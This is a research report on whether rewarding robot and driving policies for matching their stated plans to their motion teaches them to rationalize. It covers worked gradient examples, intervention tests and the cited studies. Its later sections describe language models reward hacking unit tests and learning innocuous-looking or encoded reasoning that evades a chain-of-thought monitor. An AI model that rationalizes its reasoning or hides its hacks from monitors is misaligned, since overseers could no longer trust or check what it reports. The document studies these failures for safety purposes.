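# Training robot policies to match their words to their motion, and whether it teaches them to rationalize

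## Robot policies that state a plan before they move

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the motion of a robot or a vehicle. Researchers usually build one by taking a vision-language model, which can already describe pictures in words, and training it further on recordings of robots or cars. Some of these policies output text before they output motion. A driving policy approaching a cyclist from behind might first produce the sentence "slow down for the cyclist" and then a trajectory, the list of positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds. Researchers call such text an embodied chain of thought, after the chain of thought that language models write before they answer a question. It can include a description of the scene, a plan and an intended movement. The stated plan is the part that describes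 what the robot will do next.

The design of such a policy does not guarantee that the car will brake after the policy says it will. Developers have therefore begun to reward policies during training when their words and motion agree. A policy can earn this reward by following its stated plan, which is what the developers want, or by stating a plan that fits a motion it would have produced anyway. It is an open question which of these the reward teaches, and the answer depends a good deal on how the text and the motion connect inside the policy.

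### Two routes to the motion

For each decision, the car's network receives the camera images and the car's recent movement as tokens, the small units in which these models handle all their data. It then produces the sentence about the cyclist one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The motion comes after the sentence, and designs differ in how they produce it.

In the simplest design, the same network writes the plan and then produces tokens that stand for movement. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy built from OpenVLA, an open-source robot-arm policy that divides each dimension of the arm's movement into 256 steps and uses a token for each step. The movement tokens come after the text, but the image tokens are still in the sequence, and the network draws on both the text and the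 image.

Other designs use a separate action decoder to generate the motion. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model of this type, trained with a reward for matching its words to its trajectory. The decoder receives the main network's stored internal state for the images, the car's recent movement and the text. In ten steps, it refines random noise into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, which cover about six seconds of driving. CoRAct, the robot-manipulation system in *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), likewise gives its action decoder both the observation and the written reasoning.

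Two routes lead from the camera to the wheels. In the first, the network generates the sentence from the image, and the sentence shapes the motion. The second is direct, because the part of the network that outputs the motion also receives the image, including the cyclist, whatever the sentence contains. The direct route can work well on its own. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *ThinkAct* that their action model "can operate in the target environment using perception alone", and they had trained it on a large collection of robot demonstrations before connecting it to the model that does the reasoning.

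Systems differ in how much the stated plan can affect the motion. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compares several driving models and finds quite different connections between the two. In ORION, the planner takes an internal vector from the language model as input, not the sentence the model writes. In OmniDrive, the part that outputs the trajectory does not receive the reasoning at all. By contrast, *R³* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reasoning model to write short instructions, such as "move the red block left", for a separate low-level policy that the researchers leave unchanged. That policy receives the camera images and the instruction but not the overall goal, such as a V-shape made of three particular blocks, so the goal can influence its actions only through the instruction.

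For the common case, where the motion depends on both text and image, the policy π factors like this:

π(text, action | observation) = π(text | observation) × π(action | text, observation)

The left-hand side is the probability that the policy produces a certain text and action, given what the cameras show. The right-hand side multiplies the probability of the text given the observation by the probability of the action given both the text and the observation. Including the observation in the last factor gives the policy a direct route from the cameras to the action. Without it, the observation could affect what the car does only through the text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses something close to this as its strictest standard. Each stage of the reasoning depends only on the stage before it, and the action only on the last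 stage, so overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" has to make the car turn right. Working policies are not built to meet this standard, and it is hard to see how they could with short sentences. "Slow down for the cyclist" does not specify how hard to brake or where the edge of the lane runs. The decoder needs the image for those details, but the image also shows the cyclist, so the decoder can respond to the cyclist without using the text.

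### How developers train these policies

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect examples that each contain an observation, a text and a motion, and adjust the network to assign a higher probability to the recorded text and motion. With the factorization above, this means raising log π(text | observation) + log π(action | text, observation), averaged over the examples. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) weights the text term and the action term separately. Neither term compares the text with the motion. The action term rewards predicting the motion accurately from the text and image together, so where the image alone is enough, the network can get the motion right without using the text.

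Recordings of robots and cars rarely include a narration, so developers add one later. Zawalski and colleagues used the robot's own position data to compute the direction of the arm over the next four time steps, turned it into one of 729 stock phrases such as "move left", and then prompted a large language model to write a plan and a brief explanation of the movement. For *Alpamayo-R1*, human annotators labeled what the car did by watching the six seconds after the moment of decision, but they could cite as causes only what was visible in the two seconds before it. In both datasets, the texts explain a motion that had already been recorded. When the trained policy runs, it produces the text before there is any motion to explain, so learning from these texts does not make it a rationalizer. But supervised fine-tuning on them teaches the policy which words go with which motions, and leaves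 open whether the words cause the motion.

Reinforcement learning usually comes second. The policy now produces its own texts and motions, and a reward function gives each a number. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several outputs for the same input and compares them with each other. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, the advantage of output *i* is

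A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the driving policy makes five attempts at the cyclist scene. Two earn a reward of 1 and three earn 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the two good attempts get an advantage of about +1.22 and the other three about −0.82. Training then makes the good attempts more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty for drifting too far from the original model limits the change. If all five attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the rewards from that scene don't change the policy.

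The reward can be anything a program can compute. For driving, it is often closeness to what a human driver did. Developers measure this as average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted and reference trajectories, where lower is better. The reward can also depend on whether the stated plan and the motion agree. Any rule or model that checks for this agreement is a consistency check, and its result becomes a consistency reward when developers train on it.

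### Why developers want the text

Researchers first trained robot policies to state a plan before moving in order to improve performance. Zawalski and colleagues trained their policy to restate the task, list a plan, pick the current sub-task, name a movement, and locate the gripper and objects in the image, in that order, before every movement. In 314 trials per policy on a real robot arm, it succeeded 66% of the time with a familiar camera angle and 64% with an unfamiliar one. OpenVLA, which used the same base model and robot data but no reasoning, reached 44% and 30%. Reasoning therefore raised the success rate by an average of 28 percentage points, but it required about 350 tokens per step, compared with 7 for OpenVLA.

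The higher success rate is only weak evidence that the arm acts on its words. A later paper, *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), tested several explanations for why reasoning helps robot policies and found that a policy trained on reasoning text can skip the text at run time and still keep the improved performance. Much of the benefit seems to come from what the network learns about scenes while being trained to describe them. Wu, Qu and colleagues did find an extra benefit from reasoning at run time in two simulated environments, but in their design the low-level policy has no other access to the goal.

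The text also helped people diagnose failures. When Zawalski and colleagues' robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, the text showed that the policy had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver, and the arm had reached for the hammer. People could also use the text to correct the robot. On the hardest tasks, the policy alone succeeded 32% of the time. When an operator could interrupt once with a remark like "the cup is tall", and a language model rewrote the reasoning to fit, the success rate rose by a reported 48%, so in that policy, at least, the text had some influence on the arm's motion.

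Stating a plan in text can also help with oversight. *Alpamayo-R1* lists safety cross-checks during driving as one advantage of reasoning in text. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) treats the text as a safety interface. Its monitor sees the images and the reasoning but not the policy's internals, and it predicted a judge's verdict on whether the reasoning was correct with roughly 85–89% accuracy. Such a monitor can improve safety only if the stated reasoning is connected to what the car does next.

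Zawalski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that reasoning chains "often correlate strongly with the executed actions", but warned in the same passage that inspecting the text is not a bullet-proof method, since the model could state one plan and deviate from it in the final action. They supported the claim about correlation with examples. Researchers have since measured how often text and motion match, with widely different results. Manalu and colleagues examined 202 scenes from one benchmark in which the text of AutoVLA, a driving policy, committed to left or right. The trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of them. For DeepThinkVLA, a manipulation policy, *When Reasoning Helps Action* reports that the motion followed the stated intention to grasp or release in 9.0% of cases. The two figures measure different things on different machines, but they show that words and motion can't generally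 be assumed to match.

### Consistent, faithful and rationalized text

A policy is consistent when its motion matches its stated plan, for example when it outputs "slow down for the cyclist" and the car slows down. Foutter and colleagues found an inconsistent case when they used an image generator to insert a cyclist into a real driving scene. A policy they had trained only to reduce trajectory error produced text about the need to slow down, then a trajectory that sped up.

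Text is faithful when it reflects the process that produced the action, so that changing the text would change the action accordingly. If someone replaces "slow down for the cyclist" with "the road is clear, keep your speed" and the car then keeps its speed, the text was faithful, even if following it endangers the cyclist. Faithful text can therefore be wrong. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) shows a simulated scene in which the reasoning calls for a lane change that the road does not allow, and the car follows it off the recorded path. The paper proposes reducing the text's influence at such moments, so developers should not always want more faithfulness.

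Rationalized text agrees with the action because it was fitted to an action chosen on other grounds. Suppose the decoder brakes because it detects, directly from the image, that the brake lights of the van ahead have come on. There is also a cyclist at the roadside, and the network has learned that sentences about cyclists match braking. The network writes "slow down for the cyclist", and the car slows down. The text is consistent with the action, but if it were replaced with "keep your speed", the car would still slow down because of the van.

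A policy can fit its sentence to the braking even though it outputs the sentence first. The image largely determines the motion in advance, so a network that receives the image can learn to write a sentence that suits the coming motion. In the notation from above, the extreme case is π(action | text, observation) = π(action | observation) for every possible text. The text then has no effect on the motion, yet the two can always agree because both depend on the same image. Foutter and colleagues note that a policy can produce reasoning that is fully consistent by their own criterion while it computes the action along a path that bypasses the reasoning. Most real policies will fall between this extreme and full dependence on the text.

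Papers use these words differently. Wu, Li and colleagues define "embodied CoT faithfulness" as the expectation that the robot's actions bring about the outcome in its text. In their example of a failure, the robot states a plan to pick up the soup, then grasps the cream cheese. In this report's terms, that is a failure of consistency, and it may show only that the arm is clumsy.

Consistency checks come in four main kinds:

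- A rule on motion labels, as in *Alpamayo-R1*, translates the trajectory into meta-actions, simple labels such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the intention in the text.
- A learned critic, such as the Pinocchio model of Foutter and colleagues, is a network that its developers have trained on labelled examples to give a verdict of consistent or inconsistent.
- A vision-language judge is a general-purpose model that gets the text together with pictures of the scene and the planned motion, and answers whether they fit.
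- A check by simulated outcome, which Wu, Li and colleagues use, runs the candidate motion in a simulator first and then asks a vision-language model whether the result matches the plan.

All four use the policy's output, or what would happen if the robot carried it out. None of them can distinguish the car that brakes because of its sentence from the car that brakes because of the van. That requires an intervention test, which changes the text and measures whether the motion changes to match.

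## Why a reward for agreement can change the words instead of the motion

A consistency reward depends only on whether the text and the motion match. Suppose the policy in the cyclist scene outputs "keep your speed" and then brakes. The braking may have been right and the sentence wrong, or the plan may have been sound and the policy failed to carry it out. The reward is 0 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether to correct the text or the motion.

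Training then adjusts both halves. In GRPO and similar methods, the update for each attempt is proportional to its advantage A times the gradient of the log-probability of the whole output, which splits into two terms:

A × ∇[log π(text | observation) + log π(action | text, observation)]

The same A multiplies both terms. When A is negative, the update makes the policy less likely to write "keep your speed" in this scene, and less likely to brake after writing it. Over many updates, the policy can learn to keep its speed whenever it writes "keep your speed". It can also learn to write "slow down" in scenes where it was going to brake anyway, which earns the same reward without changing the driving. *Alpamayo-R1* presents this joint updating as a benefit. One reason it gives for representing motion as tokens during training is that GRPO can then refine the reasoning and its consistency with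 the action together.

### How words that come first can follow the motion

The policy sees the images when it writes, so over many attempts the reward teaches it to fit its words to the motion that follows. If scenes with a cyclist ahead nearly always end in braking, then only sentences about slowing down earn the reward in those scenes. The more predictable the motion is from the images, the more closely the policy can fit its words to it.

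In many robot tasks, the images predict the motion well. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that several policies kept a high success rate without language input on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm still reached mostly for the object it had learned to grasp in that scene. In driving, a small version of *Alpamayo-R1* fine-tuned to output only trajectories had an error of 0.834 m over six seconds, counting the best of six predictions, compared with 0.794 m for the version with reasoning. On harder scenes the gap was wider, 0.994 m against 0.868 m. Reasoning text, or training on it, helps, but the images, the route and the car's recent movement already determine most of the trajectory.

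Language models, too, can write reasoning that depends on an answer they have already formed. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five models two-choice questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Just before each model began its reasoning, they recorded its internal activations and used a linear probe to predict its final answer. The probe's AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They then pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote. The answer often flipped, much more often than after random pushes of the same size. The reasoning sometimes changed to support the new answer, and in one case the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The experiment tested only language models answering questions, so it leaves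 open how often robot policies work this way.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration made for this report, not a measurement. In a certain scene, a policy writes "brake" with probability p = 0.4 and "go" otherwise. It brakes with probability q = 0.95, independently of the text. Agreement earns 1 and disagreement earns 0, so the expected reward is

R = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41

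A network stores such a probability as a logit, a number without upper or lower limit that a softmax function converts into a probability. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the gradient for policies of this kind. For a single decision, the gradient on an option's logit is the option's probability times its advantage, meaning how much more reward it brings than the policy's average. Writing "brake" brings an expected reward of q, which is (1 − p)(2q − 1) above the average. The action works the same way with p and q exchanged:

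- gradient on the text's logit: p(1 − p)(2q − 1) = 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.216
- gradient on the action's logit: q(1 − q)(2p − 1) = 0.95 × 0.05 × (−0.2) = −0.0095

The text changes about 23 times faster than the action. The minus sign means that the action at first shifts very slightly away from braking, because "go" is still the more common text. After ten updates with a step size of 1, p has risen from 0.40 to 0.82, and q only from 0.950 to 0.955. Agreement has risen from 41% to about 80%, nearly all of it because the text changed.

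If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the policy writes "brake" 95% of the time but brakes only 40% of the time, the action changes 23 times faster than the words, which is what the developers want. In this example, whichever probability is nearer to one half always changes faster. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) contains the general result that a nearly deterministic softmax policy has gradients close to zero. Developers often train a policy on a lot of recorded motion before they reward agreement. If that leaves the motion closer to deterministic than the words, the words should change more, though nobody seems to have measured this in a robot policy.

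The text and the action are like two players who share one payoff. *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation* (2023) analyses a similar game, with two moves per player and a penalty for failing to match. It has two equilibria, one for each matching pair. Plain gradient updates never leave the players mismatched, but they may lead to either pair. In the braking scene, writing "go" and driving on satisfies the consistency reward as well as writing "brake" and braking. If the policy writes "brake" with probability p = 0.1 and brakes with probability q = 0.6, the gradient would be −0.192 on the action and only 0.018 on the text. The reward would therefore mostly change the action to fit the text, teaching the car to brake less in a scene that calls for braking.

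### Two policies with the same score

Suppose two trained policies face a scene that calls for braking, and both write "brake". Policy A brakes with probability 0.95 whatever the text is. Policy B brakes with probability 0.95 after "brake" and 0.05 after "go".

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Text and motion agree | 95% | 95% |
| Probability of braking after "brake" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of braking after someone replaces the text with "go" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
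| Effect of replacing the text | 0 | 0.90 |

Neither a consistency reward nor a reward for good driving can separate these two policies in this scene, because both policies produce the same outputs equally often. Foutter and colleagues formally state that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

The difference matters when someone uses the text for more than a description. An operator can steer Policy B by editing its sentence, but not Policy A. A monitor that reads Policy A's sentence may work well for a long time, because "brake" still predicts braking in familiar scenes. It will go wrong in scenes where the network's sentence and motion respond to different things, which is most likely to happen in unfamiliar scenes.

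Real policies show similar but less clear-cut patterns. Manalu and colleagues edited the text of several driving policies and measured how much further the trajectory moved than it did after a harmless paraphrase. AutoVLA resembles Policy A. Its trajectory usually ended on the stated side, but on one benchmark, replacing its decision sentence with one from another scene moved the trajectory by only 0.012 m on average, and negating the decision moved it by 0.016 m. Freely rewriting the decision moved it by 0.196 m, compared with 2.37 m for blanking the cameras. Alpamayo-1.5, a later model in the *Alpamayo-R1* family, reacted more to changes in meaning, which moved its trajectory up to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Yet its trajectory ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes. One policy can therefore match its text more often than another while depending on it less. The researchers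 did not test whether a consistency reward had produced either pattern.

### What tips the balance

Developers rarely use a consistency reward alone, and the other parts of training affect whether the words or the motion change. A task reward holds the motion in place. The one in *Alpamayo-R1* penalizes distance from the human driver's trajectory, collisions and jerky movement. In the worked example, suppose braking itself earned an extra reward w. The gradient on the action would become q(1 − q)(2p − 1 + w), and any w above 0.2 would outweigh the text's pull towards "go". Only the text could then change towards agreement.

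Grading the text against a reference discourages the policy from changing its words to match its motion. During reinforcement learning, *Alpamayo-R1* also uses a large reasoning model to grade each generated text from 0 to 5 against a reference written for the same scene. A text scores 5 only if both the behavior and its causes match the reference. If the reference calls for slowing down, the policy loses reward by writing anything else, so it has to change its motion to reach agreement without that loss. This favors the outcome developers want, which is motion that follows the correct text, provided that the motion isn't already fixed.

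In practice, training often fixes both the text and the motion to references from the same recorded drive. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the model that writes the automatic labels receives the video, the car's recorded trajectory and its meta-actions, and the later consistency check uses the same set of meta-actions. A policy can learn its words from the labels and its motion from the recording, and the two will agree because both come from the same drive. If text and action each independently match the human driver 95% of the time, they agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases even though neither influences the other.

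A result from Foutter and colleagues is compatible with this. They trained one policy with reinforcement learning to reduce trajectory error, without rewarding it for matching its text. On held-out German drives, a judge model rated the trajectory as fitting the stated meta-action in 73.6% of outputs, up from 60.1% before that training. Agreement may have risen because the motion moved closer to the human driver's, which the text already described. But the policy may also have become better at carrying out its own meta-actions, and the percentages can't distinguish between these explanations.

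Developers can also restrict which part of the system the reward changes. In *From Reasoning to Action*, it changes only the random noise from which the decoder generates the motion, so it cannot change the text. In *R³*, the reward can change only the words. They are still not rationalized in the sense of Policy A, because the goal can reach the motion only through them. Training that changes the text is therefore a fault only when the goal can also reach the motion without going through the text.

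### Does the order of generation prevent this?

The worked example assumed that the action ignores the text, which loads the dice. Real policies feed the text into whatever produces the motion, and following a useful input might be easier to learn than ignoring it. The example can include this. Let the policy brake with probability b after "brake" and g after "go". The expected reward becomes pb + (1 − p)(1 − g), and the gradients are

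- on the logit of b: p × b(1 − b), which is never negative
- on the logit of g: −(1 − p) × g(1 − g), which is never positive
- on the text's logit: p(1 − p)(b + g − 1)

So the reward always pushes the action towards following the text, with more braking after "brake" and less after "go", which counts in favor of consistency rewards. But the push is small. Starting from p = 0.4 and b = g = 0.95, the gradients on the action are 0.019 and −0.0285, while the gradient on the text is still 0.216. As the policy writes "go" less often, the factor (1 − p) shrinks, so it learns less about what to do after "go". Policy A always writes "brake" here, so its response to "go" is never tested and that gradient is exactly zero. Other scenes could teach it how to respond to "go", but in those scenes the images usually show a clear road as well.

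Whether a policy learns to rely on its text should then depend on how much it needs the text. Evidence from robot arms suggests that this reliance can be strong. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA an instruction with the wrong object in it, and the policy's success rate fell. Replacing its reasoning with the text it writes when the instruction is correct recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. This test used the part of LIBERO where language alone determines the goal. Corrupting the reasoning lowered success most there, which fits the idea that policies use the text when they can't work out what to do from the images. Policies trained on reasoning can often skip the text at run time, but in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, the policy that wrote it out in full performed best on a real arm.

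In driving, the text seems to matter less. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) introduced a large set of driving examples with reasoning and compared models with and without different inputs. Removing the car's own state and its navigation command greatly reduced planning scores, while removing the reasoning changed them only slightly. The paper proposes that the reasoning is "an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator". Manalu and colleagues object that such comparisons concern separately trained models, so they can't establish whether a given model's trajectory depends on what its text means. The same limit applies to *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which asked driving models questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead had the light been red, and had them predict the trajectory for the changed scene. Across models, accuracy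 on the questions was statistically uncorrelated with accuracy on the trajectories. Skill with causal language evidently doesn't guarantee matching skill in motion, but this result doesn't show that any one model ignores its text.

Language-model experiments also suggest that written reasoning is more likely to be rationalization when the model could answer without it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports tests in which researchers stopped models after each reasoning step and asked for the answer at once. The answer was almost never available early and built up over the steps, which is evidence against the idea that the models had decided before they reasoned. Cox and colleagues found something similar on their logic task. Their probes were nearly perfect on questions that the models could answer without reasoning, but much weaker on the logic task, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.88. Written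 reasoning also raised one model's accuracy on that task from 65.4% to 89.6%. Braking for a visible cyclist seems more like a question that a model can answer at once, while a long assembly task, where each step depends on the ones before, may be more like the logic problems. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that rationalized text is most likely in ordinary driving, where agreement is also easiest to reward.

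Another result from Cox and colleagues complicates the comparison of Policies A and B. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted misleading reasoning into the anachronism-spotting task, where reasoning helped least, every model changed its answer more than half the time. False text could therefore change the models' answers even when they didn't need the text to reach them. Alpamayo-1.5 behaves similarly. Manalu and colleagues found that deleting its text moved the trajectory only 0.005 m more than a paraphrase did, while rewriting the decision moved it 0.639 m more. A policy may therefore settle its motion from the images and write a sentence to match, yet still respond to a different sentence if someone supplies one. A test that only replaces the text would class this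 policy with Policy B, but deleting the text as well would reveal the difference.

### Capacity and intent

Even a small robot policy can rationalize, because it doesn't need to hold a hidden plan while it writes another. It has to learn to associate a picture of a cyclist with braking, and also with a sentence about slowing down. The trajectory-only driving model mentioned earlier had half a billion parameters and learned the first association without any text. The smallest model that Cox and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion, and their probe predicted its answers about anachronisms with an AUC of 0.988 before it began to reason. Limited capacity may well protect against rationalization in tasks that take several steps of inference, since a small model can't reach the answer without writing the steps down, but it offers little protection when the policy can choose a motion directly from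 the image.

A policy can learn to give misleading explanations without any intent to deceive. The language model in OpenAI's experiment with a reasoning monitor was cheating on its tasks, but a car that brakes correctly for a van and writes about a cyclist has nothing to conceal. Ordinary training for accuracy can produce misleading explanations, as researchers found in 2019 with text classifiers. In these systems, a generator read a whole review and selected a few words as the rationale, and a predictor trained alongside it guessed the review's label from those words alone. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) points out that the generator could select a comma for one label and a period for the other. The predictor would then be highly accurate, but the rationale would explain nothing. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a milder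 case in an actual system trained on beer reviews. The system tended to select color words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown", which can serve as a code for the label. It reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full review.

In those classifiers, the predictor received only the words selected from the review. Replacing those words would have changed its output, yet they could still fail to explain it. A robot policy with no direct route from the camera to the wheels would be open to the same problem, because the part that writes the text still receives the images and could decide the motion before writing. A consistency check based on the ordinary meaning of words would at least catch a comma that stands for "brake", but it would pass "slow down for the cyclist" when the policy was braking for the van.

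## What happened when language models were trained against checks on their reasoning

Researchers have trained language models against checks on their written reasoning, and the results give some idea of what a consistency reward might do to a robot policy. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, examined models that write computer programs. A model earns its reward when its program passes unit tests, which are short automatic checks that the code gives the expected output. Sometimes it can get past the tests without solving the problem. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what its developers intended. A second language model, the monitor, read the first model's reasoning for signs of hacking.

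Baker and colleagues then trained against the monitor, so the model lost reward when its reasoning revealed a hack. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) summarize this kind of result in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*: the reasoning about the hack disappears, but the hacking continues. The remaining reasoning is obfuscated, meaning that a monitor can no longer tell from it what the model is doing. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that OpenAI recommended training only against monitors without access to the reasoning, but finds that reasoning can become obfuscated even then.

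Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) point out in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that Baker and colleagues did not show that the model had been using the suppressed reasoning to work out its hacks. The model may have been able to hack without writing about it, in which case leaving the words out would not have hindered it. This is the more relevant possibility for robot policies, since a driving policy can often select braking directly from the image.

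### A similar experiment with smaller models

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained models with 7 billion parameters against a monitor on three tasks, each with a shortcut built in. In the programming task, they gave the model two of three unit tests and based the reward only on those two, so code written just to pass them earned as much as a general solution. In the mathematics task, the right answer earned the reward, but so did any negative number. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. Any translation that compiled earned the reward, even if it was trivial and had lost the meaning of the original.

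To make sure the models would try the shortcuts, the researchers first trained the programming model on a few examples of hacking and put hints in the mathematics model's prompt. The experiment therefore shows what happens to the reasoning once a model has been shown a shortcut, not how often models find shortcuts without help.

The monitor was another 7-billion-parameter model. It received the problem and the reasoning, and judged whether the solution was genuine or a hack. A favorable verdict raised the reward even when the verdict was wrong. In the programming task, hacking declined for about the first 400 training steps. Then the model being trained learned to write reasoning that got past the monitor, and it went back to hacking. In the other two tasks, hacking still increased, but more slowly than it did without the monitor. In all three tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell further when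 its verdict was part of the reward than when the model trained on the task reward alone.

An invented example, not from their paper, suggests why the programming model improved and then relapsed. Suppose a hack always earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt succeeds and earns 1 half the time, and the monitor deducts 0.8 when the reasoning reveals a hack. Honest attempts then earn 0.5 on average, open hacking earns 0.2, and hacking behind innocent-looking reasoning earns 1. As long as the model has only hacked openly, training favors honest work. Once a few attempts combine a hack with innocent-looking reasoning, training favors those over both. A larger penalty wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't apply to reasoning that gets past the monitor.

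Reasoning also became misleading when the monitor's verdict wasn't part of the reward. In the mathematics and Lean tasks, monitor accuracy dropped sharply when the model was trained on the task reward alone. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar drop in models trained on faulty rewards, where monitors failed mainly by missing hacks. Using a more capable monitor raised the two detection scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, because the reasoning didn't contain the evidence the monitor needed.

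### Misleading text in plain language

The obfuscated reasoning in Anwar and colleagues' experiment was ordinary prose. A judge model scored the final models' reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility, or how easily a person could follow it, and the models trained against the monitor scored between 3.95 and 4.00 on all three tasks. The judge also scored coverage, or how completely the reasoning accounts for the final answer. Models trained against the monitor scored 1.67 in programming and 3.27 in mathematics, compared with 0.81 and 2.13 for models trained on the task reward alone. Their reasoning looked like a fuller explanation, even though the monitor had become worse at detecting hacks from it.

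Researchers have also studied whether models can learn to encode their reasoning. Skaf and colleagues penalized certain words and found that encoded reasoning emerged. Schulz and colleagues found that hiding reasoning inside innocuous text is much harder to learn than passing on a hidden message or reasoning in an openly illegible form.

That difficulty makes secret planning less of a worry, but it doesn't make rationalized text less likely, because a policy can write an ordinary sentence that fits its motion without using a hidden code.

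### A reward for reasoning that matches the answer

Outside robotics, the closest experiments to a consistency reward come from vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. In *CORA* (2026), Cao, Lu and colleagues first trained four such models of 2 to 7 billion parameters in the usual way, by rewarding correct answers in the right format. The models often wrote reasoning that pointed to one answer and then gave another, and this often became more common during training. When the two disagreed, the answer was right more often than the reasoning.

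To reward reasoning that matched the final answer, the researchers needed a classifier that took little enough compute to run on every attempt. They built a set of about 90,000 examples, which GPT-5 had labelled by whether the reasoning matched the answer, and trained a small text classifier on most of them. On the held-out examples, the classifier was right 87% of the time overall, 97% on visual puzzles and 81% on mathematics. It received the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the picture, so it could check whether the reasoning supported the answer but not whether the reasoning described the picture correctly.

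The classifier's estimated probability of a match became the consistency reward. Cao and colleagues kept it apart from the task reward when they computed the advantage of each attempt:

A_i = α × (task reward of i − group mean) / (group standard deviation) + β × (consistency reward of i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

For the puzzles they set α to 1 and β to 0.5, and switched the consistency reward on only after 400 steps. The largest model in the newer of the two families they used, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then contradicted itself much less. On a set of visual puzzles, PuzzleVQA, the share of responses with mismatched reasoning fell from 16.29% to 3.37%. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 76.10% to 76.60%. The researchers also sorted the responses into four groups:

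| PuzzleVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Task reward only | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning matches, answer right | 62.55% | 73.55% |
| Reasoning matches, answer wrong | 20.95% | 22.65% |
| Reasoning doesn't match, answer right | 12.90% | 2.85% |
| Reasoning doesn't match, answer wrong | 3.60% | 0.95% |

Most of the change is in the right answers. The share of right answers with mismatched reasoning fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of right answers with matching reasoning rose by 11. The reasoning seems to have changed to fit answers the model was already getting right. If the model had instead learned to follow the reasoning it used to write, many of those answers should have become wrong. A change in the reasoning is also what we would expect from the gradients in the braking example when a task reward keeps the answer fixed.

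Cao and colleagues prefer a more favorable reading. The model may have learned to reason better and then to take its answers from that reasoning, which would produce the same four percentages. The old reasoning was often wrong, so the reward may even have corrected the part at fault. An intervention test could distinguish the two readings, but Cao and colleagues did not run one.

One of Cao and colleagues' examples is hard to reconcile with the favorable reading. The question shows a traffic cone and a trailer and asks which is closer to the camera. Before consistency training, the model wrote that the cone looked smaller and was therefore farther away, concluded that the trailer was closer, and then answered "traffic cone", which was correct. After training, it gave the same answer and still wrote that the cone looked smaller. It also wrote that the trailer was "positioned further back in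 the scene" and concluded that the cone's size and position suggested it was closer. The text is now consistent, but looking smaller is still a poor reason to think an object is near. Cao and colleagues present such cases as improvements in which the model "revises the decisive reasoning step". One example can't show how the model reached its answer, but a model that had settled on the cone before writing anything could have produced the same text.

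The smaller models also cast doubt on the idea that agreement improves the answers. With the consistency reward, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 51.10% to 63.35%, but the share of its responses with mismatched reasoning fell only from 100% to 99.90%, so better agreement can't explain the gain. On MathVision, a mathematics set, the same model became less accurate and less consistent. The larger model's MathVision results are hard to use because the paper gives its mismatch rate before consistency training as 15.80% in one table and figures that add up to about 61% in another.

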